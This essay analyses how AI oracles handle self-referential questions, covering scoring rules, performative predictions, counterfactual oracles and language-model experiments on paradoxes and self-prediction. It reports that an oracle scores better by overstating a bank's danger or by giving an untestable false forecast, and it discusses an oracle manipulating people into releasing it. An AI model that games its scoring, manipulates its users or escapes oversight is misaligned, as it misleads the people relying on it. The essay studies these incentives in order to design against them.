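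A user can get the same kind of information from an oracle with a partly self-referential question, such as "Is it raining in Oslo, and will you answer 'no' to this question?" Like the contingent liar, this question is paradoxical only when it rains. An oracle that knows the weather says "no" on a dry day and declines to answer on a rainy one. The user learns from the refusal that it is raining, as surely as from a direct answer, although the oracle scores 0 for that response.

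This matters when the oracle has secrets to keep. Suppose a clinic's oracle must not reveal whether a certain woman is a patient. If it refuses the direct question whatever the truth is, the refusal reveals nothing. But a user can ask, "Is she a patient, and will you answer 'no' to this question?" An oracle that follows only the scoring rule says "no" if she isn't a patient and declines if she is. To keep the secret, it has to decline in both cases, even though "no" would be a true answer if she isn't a patient.

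Declining at random, as Uzquiano's Random does, protects the secret only partly. If the user starts at even odds and the oracle declines a third of the time when it could truthfully say "no", a refusal raises the probability that she is a patient to 75%. A "no" still proves that she isn't.

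## Whether scoring leads an oracle to the right value

An oracle can avoid stating falsehoods by declining to answer, but many questions call for a probability, which the designer then has to score. A common rule is the *Brier penalty*. If the oracle assigns probability p to a statement, the penalty is (1 − p)² if the statement is true and p² if it is false. For an answer of 0.9, the penalty is 0.01 if the statement is true and 0.81 if it is false.

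For ordinary questions, this rule makes honesty the best policy. Suppose the oracle gives rain tomorrow a probability of q. Its expected penalty for stating p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The second term measures how unpredictable the weather is, and the oracle can't change it. The first term is smallest when p equals q. A rule under which honest reports have the best expected score is a *proper scoring rule*. The argument assumes that q stays the same whatever number the oracle states. That assumption fails when the question is about that number.

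### Three threshold questions

Take the statement "My stated probability for this statement is below 0.3." As with the printed number, any report below 0.3 makes the statement true and is off by more than 0.7, while any other report makes it false and is off by at least 0.3. The lowest penalty is therefore 0.09, for a report of exactly 0.3.

The same calculation gives different kinds of result for other thresholds:

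| Statement about the stated probability | Cheapest report | Penalty | Values the reflection principle allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It is below 0.3" | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| "It is below 0.8" | None, but values just under 0.8 come closest | Approaches 0.04 | 0.8 |
| "It is above 0.3" | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0, 0.3 or 1 |

In the first case, the report with the lowest penalty is the value the reflection principle prescribes, 0.30, but the statement is false every time the oracle reports it. The oracle would be better calibrated if it chose at random between 0.29 and 0.30 so that the statement was true 30% of the time. Its average penalty would then be about 0.21, more than twice the penalty for always reporting 0.30.

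In the second case, reporting 0.8 makes the statement false and gives a penalty of 0.64. The penalty is 0.0441 for reporting 0.79 and 0.0404 for reporting 0.799. Each additional 9 lowers the penalty slightly, so there is no best report. If the oracle may print only two decimal places, it should print 0.79. Changing "below 0.8" to "at most 0.8" makes 0.8 the best report, with a penalty of 0.04. The reflection principle prescribes 0.8 for both wordings.

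The third statement is a truth-teller. Reporting 0 makes it false and reporting 1 makes it true, so both reports receive a penalty of 0. The penalty rules out 0.3, which receives 0.09, but it gives the oracle no reason to prefer 0 or 1.

### Caie's argument for incoherent beliefs

In 2013 Michael Caie argued that sentences like these can make it rational to have degrees of belief, or *credences*, that break the laws of probability. Campbell-Moore works through his argument with the sentence π, "My credence in π is below 1/2." A person with credences in π and its negation receives a Brier penalty for each.

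1. If her credence in π is 1/2 or more, π is false. The cheapest pair is 1/2 in π and 1 in its negation, which costs 0.25 + 0.
2. If her credence in π is below 1/2, π is true. The cheapest pairs have a credence just under 1/2 in π and 0 in its negation, and they all cost slightly more than 0.25.

The best pair is therefore a credence of 1/2 in π and 1 in its negation. This pair is incoherent, because credences in a sentence and its negation should add up to 1. The best coherent pair is 1/2 and 1/2, which has a penalty of 0.5. The incoherent pair does better because the negation of π is true at these credences, and the person is certain of it.

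This conflicts with a well-known argument for the laws of probability, which James Joyce proposed in 1998. Suppose someone has credence 1/2 in a coin landing heads and credence 1 in its not landing heads. Her penalty is 1.25 if it lands heads and 0.25 if it doesn't. With credences of 1/4 and 3/4, the penalties would be 1.125 and 0.125, so those credences are more accurate either way. For any incoherent credences, there are coherent ones that are more accurate whatever happens.

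The comparison assumes that the coin lands the same way whichever credences she has. If she lowers her credence in π from 1/2 to 1/4 and her credence in its negation from 1 to 3/4, π becomes true and her penalty rises from 0.25 to 1.125. Caie concludes that she should judge each set of credences only in the situation that would arise if she had them.

### Adopting a belief and holding it

Campbell-Moore rejects Caie's criterion, mainly because it recommends much more than incoherence about π:

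- For the sentence "My credence in this is at most 1/2," the best credence is 1/2. The sentence is then true, but the person is only half confident of it, so she is unsure of a plain fact about her own credences.
- For π and a trivially equivalent sentence such as "π or π", the best credences are 1/2 and 0.
- If credences may be negative, the best credence in "My credence in this is between −1/4 and 1/2" is −1/4. One can require credences to lie between 0 and 1, but Caie's criterion gives no reason to.

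The first case weakens Caie's position in particular. His other argument for incoherence was that the laws of probability conflict with full knowledge of one's own credences, but so does his own criterion.

The criterion also depends on the choice of penalty. Let δ be the sentence "Either my credence in δ is at most 0.5, or it is at most 0.6 and my credence in the negation of δ is at least 0.2." Under the Brier penalty, the best credences in δ and its negation are 0.6 and 0.2, with a total penalty of 0.20, compared with 0.25 for credences of 0.5 and 0. If the penalty is instead the absolute difference between credence and truth value, 0.5 and 0 are best, with a total of 0.5 compared with 0.6 for the other pair. In Joyce's original setting, a wide range of penalties leads to the same requirement of coherence.

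Campbell-Moore agrees with Jason Konek and Ben Levinstein, who distinguish the accuracy of adopting a credence from the accuracy of holding it. In their view, beliefs should fit the world, and changing the world to match a belief does not make the belief better. A person should therefore use her present credences to work out what is true and then ask which credences would be most accurate given those facts. Someone whose credence in π is 1/3 knows that π is true, so the most accurate credence is 1. If she adopts it, π becomes false and the most accurate credence is 0, but adopting that makes π true again.

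Such a person never settles, and her changes in credence are the steps of the revision theory, as Campbell-Moore shows. The person can settle if credences can instead be ranges, as in the theory built on Kripke's construction. The states that are best when evaluated with their own credences are then exactly the fixed points, and π can keep its range from 0 to 1.

Campbell-Moore also considers weighing the possible situations by one's present credences. Every coherent state then recommends itself, which makes the test too easy to pass. In her example, Sophie is certain that a coin landed tails and also certain that she is certain it landed heads. Her beliefs about her own beliefs are badly wrong, yet the test gives her no reason to change them.

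For an oracle, the dispute is partly about how it is trained. If training tries out different numbers and reinforces those that receive the lowest penalty, it rewards the act of giving an answer. Caie's criterion then describes what the oracle learns to print, even if it is a poor standard of rational belief. If a user asked for the probabilities of π and its negation, understood as statements about the printed numbers, the oracle would print 1/2 and 1.

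A designer might ask for the rational credence instead of the one that scores best. Schechter shows in *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles* that the notion of rational credence has its own paradox. He starts from the weak principle that the rational credence in "A, and the rational credence in A is 0" is 0. Let L be the sentence "The rational credence in L is 0."

1. By the principle, the rational credence in "L, and the rational credence in L is 0" is 0.
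2. The second half of that sentence is equivalent to L, so the whole is equivalent to L. The rational credence in L is therefore 0.
3. This is what L says, so we have proved L. But the rational credence in something we have proved is not 0.

Schechter describes several possible solutions, including giving up the principle, denying that L has a rational credence, and using a hierarchy of terms for rational credence like Tarski's hierarchy for truth. He warns that each has a drawback. If L has no rational credence, for example, then some apparently meaningful sentences have none, and an objective that scores reports against rational credence is undefined for those sentences.

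### Predictions that change what they predict

The number in the threshold questions settles the matter by itself. More often, an answer affects an event because people read it and act on it. Suppose that an oracle publishes the probability that a certain bank will fail this month. The more likely failure sounds, the more customers withdraw their money, so that the true probability is

0.3 + half the stated probability.

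If the oracle states 0.6, the true probability is 0.3 + 0.3, or 0.6. No other report is self-consistent, and a user who wants an accurate forecast should want this one. The expected penalty for stating 0.6 is 0.24. But if the oracle states 1, the true probability becomes 0.8 and the expected penalty falls to 0.20.

Splitting the penalty into its two terms shows why:

| Stated probability | True probability | Penalty for error | Penalty for unpredictability | Total |
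|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Exaggerating the danger adds 0.04 to the oracle's penalty for error, but it also makes the bank's fate more predictable, which lowers the penalty by 0.08. The oracle therefore scores better by overstating the danger and causing some of it. Unlike the liar question about output, this question has an accurate answer, but a different answer gets a better score.

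Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that this problem is general. They call a prediction *performative* if making it can change the outcome, and honest if it matches what the predictor believes after making it. For every strictly proper scoring rule, they construct cases in which exactly one prediction is honest and some other prediction scores better. They also show that when the prediction's influence varies smoothly at random, under mild conditions there is zero probability that any prediction strictly between the extremes is both honest and best-scoring.

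The error is limited when the influence is weak. For a yes-or-no event under the Brier penalty, the best-scoring report can be wrong by at most the strength of the influence times the report's distance from 1/2. In the bank example, the strength is 1/2 and the report is 1, so the limit is 0.25, and the actual error is 0.2. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated predictions with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen linear influence. In the 948 of 1,000 cases for which they obtained results, the average straight-line distance between the best-scoring list of five probabilities and the true list was 0.10.

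A designer who knows a limit on the influence can reduce the error. For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues construct proper scoring rules that make the error as small as one likes, but they prove that the stakes in any such rule must vary enormously with the probability. A human forecaster might earn millions for accuracy near 2/3 and only cents near 1/2, and an AI trained this way might predict badly near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small if the designer knows only a limit on the influence.

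An oracle can have more than one honest prediction to choose from. In another of their examples, a newspaper's AI predicts the probability of a bank run, and readers' reactions make three predictions honest: 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Their expected Brier penalties are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09. The rule therefore treats 0.1 and 0.9 as equally good, although the bank's customers would care whether a run was likely.

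### Training on outcomes that stay fixed

Oesterheld and colleagues also discuss training methods that don't reward the oracle for influencing events. The designer records what happened after the oracle's last answer, keeps that outcome fixed, and calculates which answer would have scored best against it. In the bank example, if the oracle first reports 0.5, the true probability becomes 0.55. Its next reports are 0.55, 0.575 and 0.5875, and they approach 0.6. The oracle gains nothing by exaggerating, because each calculation treats what happens to the bank as fixed.

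The method gives a different result for the threshold questions if the oracle jumps straight to the best answer each time. For "My stated probability is below 0.8," a report of 0.5 makes the statement true, so the next report is 1. A report of 1 makes the statement false, so the next report is 0, and the reports keep alternating between 1 and 0.

Smaller steps prevent this. Suppose that each round moves the report 1% of the way towards the outcome, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false. When the report is just below 0.8, the statement is true and the report rises by about 0.002. When the report reaches 0.8, the statement is false and the report falls by about 0.008. The report therefore takes about four steps up for each step down, so it hovers around 0.8 and the statement is true about 80% of the time. With "below 0.3", the same procedure keeps the report near 0.3, and the statement is true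 about 30% of the time.

This training thus reaches the values that the reflection principle prescribes, with the right long-run frequencies, much as a logical inductor does. But it doesn't minimise the penalty. For the threshold 0.8, the average penalty is about 0.16, four times what the oracle would incur by staying just under the threshold. For "above 0.3", a report that starts above 0.3 rises towards 1 and one that starts below it falls towards 0, so the starting point decides the answer to a truth-teller question.

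### Forecasts with conditions attached

There may also be no accurate forecast of an event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified Covid-19 example. If the forecast probability of many cases is above 1/2, the government imposes social distancing and few cases follow. Otherwise, it does nothing and many cases follow. Every forecast is therefore wrong, as is every answer to the liar question about output.

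They recommend forecasting the outcome separately for each policy. For example, the oracle can forecast many cases without distancing and few with it. The government then chooses distancing, and the forecast is correct. This works because the forecast affects the number of cases only through the policy. Boeken and colleagues prove that if a designer knows only which factors can influence which others, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the forecast can affect the outcome only through the conditions it states, such as the policy.

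But a correct forecast may not score best. Suppose the chance of many cases is 0.5 with distancing and 0.9 without it, and the government chooses whichever policy has the lower forecast. If the oracle reports the true chances, the government chooses distancing and the oracle's expected penalty is 0.25. If the oracle falsely reports 0.95 for distancing and accurately reports 0.9 for doing nothing, the government does nothing and the expected penalty is only 0.09. Nobody tests the false forecast, because the government never tries distancing.

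Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scoring rules can't in general ensure correct forecasts in such settings, and they offer two remedies. The first applies when someone uses the forecasts to choose an action. It scores the forecaster on how well the outcome serves that person's goals and adds a suitably scaled proper score. The second estimates the forecast's error separately from the unpredictability of the event.

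Two independent events with equal probabilities and the same forecast illustrate the second remedy. Each outcome counts as 1 or 0, and the penalty is found by subtracting each outcome from the stated probability and multiplying the two differences. On average, this penalty equals the square of the forecast's error. For two banks like the one above, stating 0.6 would have an expected penalty of 0 and stating 1 would have an expected penalty of 0.04, so exaggerating would no longer reduce the expected penalty. The remedy does not help with "My stated probability is below 0.3." Checking that statement twice gives the same result, so the product is the Brier penalty again.

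Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to a model of yes-or-no prediction. In that model, strictly proper scoring rules do not deter experts from manipulating events, but a simple class of scoring rules removes the incentive to do so.

### An oracle scored only on unread answers

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke address influence more directly. Their concern is a very capable oracle that might choose its answers to manipulate people, perhaps into releasing it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual oracle*, which works as follows:

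1. The oracle produces an answer without knowing whether anyone will read it.
2. With some small probability, an *erasure* occurs. Nobody ever sees the answer, and an automatic system waits for the event and scores the answer against it.
3. Otherwise the designers shut the oracle down with a reward of 0, and only then do people read the answer.

Only unread answers can earn a reward, so the oracle gives the answer that would be best if nobody read it. Suppose a bank has a 0.4 chance of failing if nobody sees a forecast. A forecast that is erased unread can't cause a bank run, so the chance stays at 0.4 whatever the oracle says. A proper scoring rule then makes 0.4 the best report, and the oracle gains nothing by exaggerating.

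*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two linked copies of the world, the actual one and one in which nobody reads the answer. The reward depends only on the second copy, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the first. In a variant from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), erasures occur only in the system's planning model, so people need not lose any real answers.

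The disadvantage is that the answer describes a world in which nobody read it. If the oracle publishes 0.4 in the bank example, the true probability becomes 0.3 + 0.2, or 0.5. Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this effect by training a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted amount. If a company would have earned 6 with the prediction unread, publishing a forecast of 6 therefore raised its profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on erased answers but not on published ones.

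This can be an advantage for warnings. Users who ask what might go wrong next year want to know what will happen if nobody acts, so that they can prevent it.

Scoring also needs a real outcome to compare with the oracle's answer. The question "Will this medical treatment work?" is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure. And if the designers respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle, the first may base its answer on what people will do after reading the second oracle's reply.

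The design assumes that the outcome doesn't depend on the oracle's answer when an erasure occurs, but this fails for the liar question about output. An erasure keeps the answer from influencing readers, but the automatic system still has it on record and must mark it false whether it is "yes" or "no". Likewise, the best report for "Will the number you give be below 0.3?" is still 0.3, with a penalty of 0.09.

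Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest a test for questions to a second kind of oracle, which can only choose answers from a short list and whose answers people always read. A question is suitable if the best answer when the oracle says nothing is still the best answer when the oracle gives it. The liar question about output fails because "no" is the best answer only if the oracle doesn't give it.

The technician's lamp, which turns red whenever the oracle outputs "no", falls between these cases. If an erasure also cuts the signal to the lamp, the lamp stays dark during every erasure. The oracle's one best answer to "Will the lamp be red in a minute?" is then "no". That answer is correct whenever an erasure occurs, but otherwise the signal reaches the lamp, which turns red and makes the published answer false.

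## How language models treat circular questions

An oracle built today would probably start as a language model, which already has ways of handling circular questions before it is trained on a truth objective. In *When Self-Reference Fails to Close*, Bae (2026) tested four language models on sets of statements about each other's truth. Many of the sets had exactly one consistent solution, but the models often called them contradictory. Bae calls these errors *phantom paradoxes*.

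### One problem in three forms

The following system is an illustration built on Bae's recipe:

- A: "B is false."
- B: "A and C are both true."
- C: "B is true."

If B were true, A would be true too, but A says that B is false. So B is false, which makes A true and C false. These are the only values that fit all three statements. Kripke's stages never assign these values, because each statement can get a value only after another has one.

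Bae compared each circular system with two rewritten versions, called twins. A *grounded twin* puts the statements in some order and replaces each statement's references to itself or to later statements with the truth values those statements have in the solution. In the order A, B, C, statement A becomes "FALSE is false", which is true. B becomes "A and FALSE are both true", which is false. C remains "B is true", which is false. The solution is the same, but a reader can now work it out one line at a time.

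A *constraint twin* is a version of a question that keeps its logic but doesn't mention truth. Here it could list four conditions for three switches: at least one of A and B is on; at least one of A and B is off; A is on or B is off; and B is on or C is off. The only solution is A on and B and C off, but finding it takes a search.

The prompt told the models to use classical logic, with no third truth value, and to consider every assignment that met all the conditions. They then had to classify one item as TRUE, FALSE, UNDERDETERMINED or INCONSISTENT. The correct label is INCONSISTENT for a liar and UNDERDETERMINED for a truth-teller. If a system has only one solution, the correct label is TRUE or FALSE.

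### How often the models saw a contradiction

The main test used 56 circular systems with one solution, all of them ungrounded. Bae fixed the hypotheses and tests before collecting the first response, though the idea itself came from a small pilot with the same models. The models were Gemma-2-9B from Google, two Llama models from Meta and Qwen3-VL-8B from Alibaba. This is how often each wrongly answered INCONSISTENT:

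| Model | Circular system | Grounded twin | Constraint twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 62% | 4% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 55% | 44% | 23% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 8% | 4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 12% | 1% | 5% |

On average, the models gave this answer 31.0 percentage points more often for circular systems than for grounded twins (95% confidence interval 25.9 to 36.2) and 36.4 points more often than for constraint twins (30.4 to 42.2). Both differences passed the pre-set tests. The difference between circular systems and grounded twins was significant in three of the four models. The exception was Llama-3.2-11B, which also called many grounded twins inconsistent.

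The word "true" doesn't explain the effect. When Bae replaced the statements with registers that are on or off, the gap to the grounded twins was 32.1 points, compared with 29.9 with the original wording.

Another possible explanation is that circular text is unusual. To test this, Bae also compared the circular systems with grounded controls matched on *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text is under a given model, and found a gap of 37.1 points. This adds less than it seems to, because in 159 of the 171 matches the control was the grounded twin itself. Qwen, which rarely made the error, also had matches for only 12 systems, so it counted for less in the average. The likelihoods are better evidence against this explanation, since every model gave each circular system a higher probability per word fragment than its grounded twin.

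Difficulty alone doesn't produce the INCONSISTENT verdict, since the models solved only 18% of the constraint twins, against 32% of the circular systems and 72% of the grounded twins. But the models seldom answered INCONSISTENT to constraints even when it was right. On 36 further systems with no consistent assignment, they gave that answer 64% of the time in the circular form and 16% in the constraint form. Restating a problem as constraints thus removes false alarms partly by making the models less likely to report any contradiction. Bae suggests passing the restated problem to an external solver, which would avoid this.

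### A sentence about itself

Bae also tested single English sentences, including this one:

"Both are the case: this very sentence is true; this very sentence is false."

If the sentence is true, both halves hold, so it is also false, which is impossible. If it is false, its first half fails, so the two halves don't both hold, which is consistent with the sentence being false. The correct label is therefore FALSE. Replacing "Both are" with "At least one is" changes the correct label to TRUE, because if the new sentence were false, its second half would hold and make it true.

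Qwen labelled every liar INCONSISTENT and every truth-teller UNDERDETERMINED, and it got every grounded sentence right. It was also right about ungrounded true sentences, such as the "at least one" version. But it labelled all eight ungrounded false sentences INCONSISTENT. It seems to have treated sentences that contradict themselves, and are therefore false, as sentences that can't consistently be either true or false.

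Across the board, the four models responded INCONSISTENT 23.4 points more often to ungrounded sentences than to grounded ones with the same correct answer. The difference was 37.5 points for false sentences but only 9.4 for true ones, and only Llama-3.2-11B contributed to the difference for true sentences. Contradictory content may therefore explain much of the overall difference. The test used only 16 families of wording, and Bae treats it as supporting evidence.

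### Which theory the errors resemble

Bae suggests that the models treat truth recursion they can't resolve as a sign of contradiction. This rule gives the right answer for the liar paradox but the wrong one for every circular system that has a solution.

The error looks like Kripke's evaluation with a wrong last step. Kripke also leaves these statements without a value in the least fixed point, but he doesn't call them paradoxical for that reason, and the statements in the example above have values in the largest intrinsic fixed point. The prompt had asked for classical search, which doesn't support the verdict either, because it finds the solution.

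The models don't seem to follow the revision theory. In the example, if one starts from any guess about A, B and C and repeatedly re-evaluates all three at once, the values settle on the solution within three rounds. Fifteen of Bae's 56 systems settle like this from every guess. The models called these inconsistent only slightly less often than the other 41. Gemma did so 57% of the time against 63% for the others, and Llama-3.3-70B 43% against 55%. Bae made this comparison after seeing the results, so it is only suggestive.

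These results don't show that the models carry out Kripke's stages internally. In the main test, every circular system was also ungrounded, so either property could have triggered the verdict. The errors are also not uniform, since Qwen solved 64% of the circular systems.

The answer "these statements are inconsistent" is false here, so it would score worse than declining to answer. Training an oracle only on genuine paradoxes would reward the habit of calling circular statements inconsistent, so Bae recommends that tests include circular systems with solutions.

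### Measurements inside the models

Bae also looked for traces of the problem in the models' internal activity. For each model, Bae used simple arithmetic statements to find a direction in that activity that separates true from false, then measured how far the activity at the end of each question leaned towards the correct answer. It leaned 0.31 standard deviations further for grounded twins than for circular systems. The difference was small but appeared in all four models.

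Two other predictions failed. Bae expected circular systems to cause larger revisions in the last third of a model's layers, but found no difference. Bae also expected attention, which controls how much each part of the text affects the others, to be spread more widely. With matched wording, the spread instead decreased by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The second failure is notable because an earlier experiment by Bae, with 300 prompts and the same four models, found much wider attention for paradoxes than for harmless self-reference. Those prompts differed in wording and length as well as in logic, which can affect such measures.

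The constraint twins didn't fit the predictions either. The models' internal lean towards the correct answer was about as weak for the twins as for the circular systems, yet the models rarely called the twins inconsistent. An unsettled value therefore isn't enough to produce that verdict, and Bae suggests that the system must also contain statements about truth.

Bae used only English, one prompt format and four open models, none of which is near the frontier in late 2026. Closed models and models trained for long reasoning may do better. Individual answers were also unstable. Rerunning 256 prompts one at a time instead of in batches reproduced only 175 of the labels. The average gap remained, at 30.5 points compared with 27.3 for the same prompts in batches.

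### Can a model predict what it will say?

The liar question about output poses a different problem because it concerns what the model is about to print. If the question is asked indirectly, for instance as a question about a lamp wired to the oracle's output, the oracle can recognise the paradox only if it can predict its own answer.

Experiments on such self-prediction began in 2024. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Laine and colleagues found that several models could predict their own replies to some extent, and Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behavior did so better than other models trained to predict that model.

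*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) asked models to predict, without reasoning beforehand, the first, second or third word of their own answer to a creative-writing prompt, then compared the prediction with the answer the model gave when asked normally. The rate of exact matches ranged from 38% for Hermes 4 405B to 60% for Llama-3.3-70B. Across this and three other tasks, models tended to predict themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

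Language models are far from reliable at predicting their own outputs. An oracle would need this skill to answer nested questions like those used to solve Boolos's puzzle. A yes-or-no reply is easier to predict than a word of creative writing, but an oracle that often mispredicts its own words can't safely claim to know what it would say.

Models are even worse at predicting their general habits. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how 12 model configurations behaved in nine evaluations, such as whether they gave up a correct answer under pressure, and asked each to predict its own rates. The predictions correlated with behaviour at 0.04, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Showing a model the exact test items raised this to 0.24. But the correlation was 0.28 when the same question was about "capable AI agents in general", and a model's behaviour correlated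 at 0.35 with other models' predictions about themselves. Asking about "you" mainly made the answers more flattering.

Training helps models predict their own individual replies. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on 30,000 examples in which the model had to predict a property of its next response, such as its second word. Accuracy on new categories of prompt rose from 45.8% to 73.6% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 34.2% to 70.2% for Qwen3-30B. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored about 43% for either model, so before training Llama was barely above that level and Qwen was below it. The same training hardly improved the models' predictions of how they usually behave.

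### Training that moves its own target

In a second experiment, Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of how often those models answered "yes" to various kinds of question. The models became better at predicting these habits, but the training also changed the habits, so the records became out of date. The designer can measure the new behaviour and train again, but that may change it again. A model would match its training data only at a fixed point, where training on a record of its behaviour leaves that behaviour unchanged. Gemma-4-31B changed little and came close to a fixed point after one round, while Llama-3.3-70B changed about five times as much.

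This resembles the bank forecasts, except that the change comes from training instead of from readers. Blandfort and Pawar report only one round, so it is unknown whether repeated rounds would converge.

### Self-knowledge or a good outside guess

Researchers disagree about whether a model that predicts itself well has *privileged access*, meaning information about itself that an outside observer lacks. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested this directly by training Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on claims about how their own answers would change if the prompt changed, and separately on the same kind of claims about each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence mixed.

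Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, hold that introspection also requires a model to represent its own internal states as such. They point out that Binder and colleagues' result could come from a model simply running the computation that would produce its answer. An oracle facing the liar question about output wouldn't need more than that, because it only has to get the word right, by any method.

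In all these experiments, the researchers ask for a prediction in one conversation and record the behaviour in another, so the prediction can't change the behaviour it describes. In the liar question about output, however, the prediction is the output. Even an oracle that predicted its own output perfectly could not give a true answer, so it could only decline.

### Objectives that remain untested

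None of these studies trained a model on the repaired objectives. A Kripkean objective would reward "true" and "false" only for grounded statements. Bae's circular systems would suit it well, because classical logic and the least fixed point give different results for them. An experimenter could train a model on small systems and test whether it distinguishes grounded from ungrounded statements in larger ones, or only learns to withhold an answer whenever statements form a loop.

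A probabilistic version would ask a model for its probability that "the number you are about to state is below 0.3", and train it on whether that turned out to be true. Small training steps should make the answers settle near 0.3, but these studies don't test whether this happens in a real model. They also don't test whether a model allowed to decline questions would decline the liar question about its output and still answer the ordinary questions around it.
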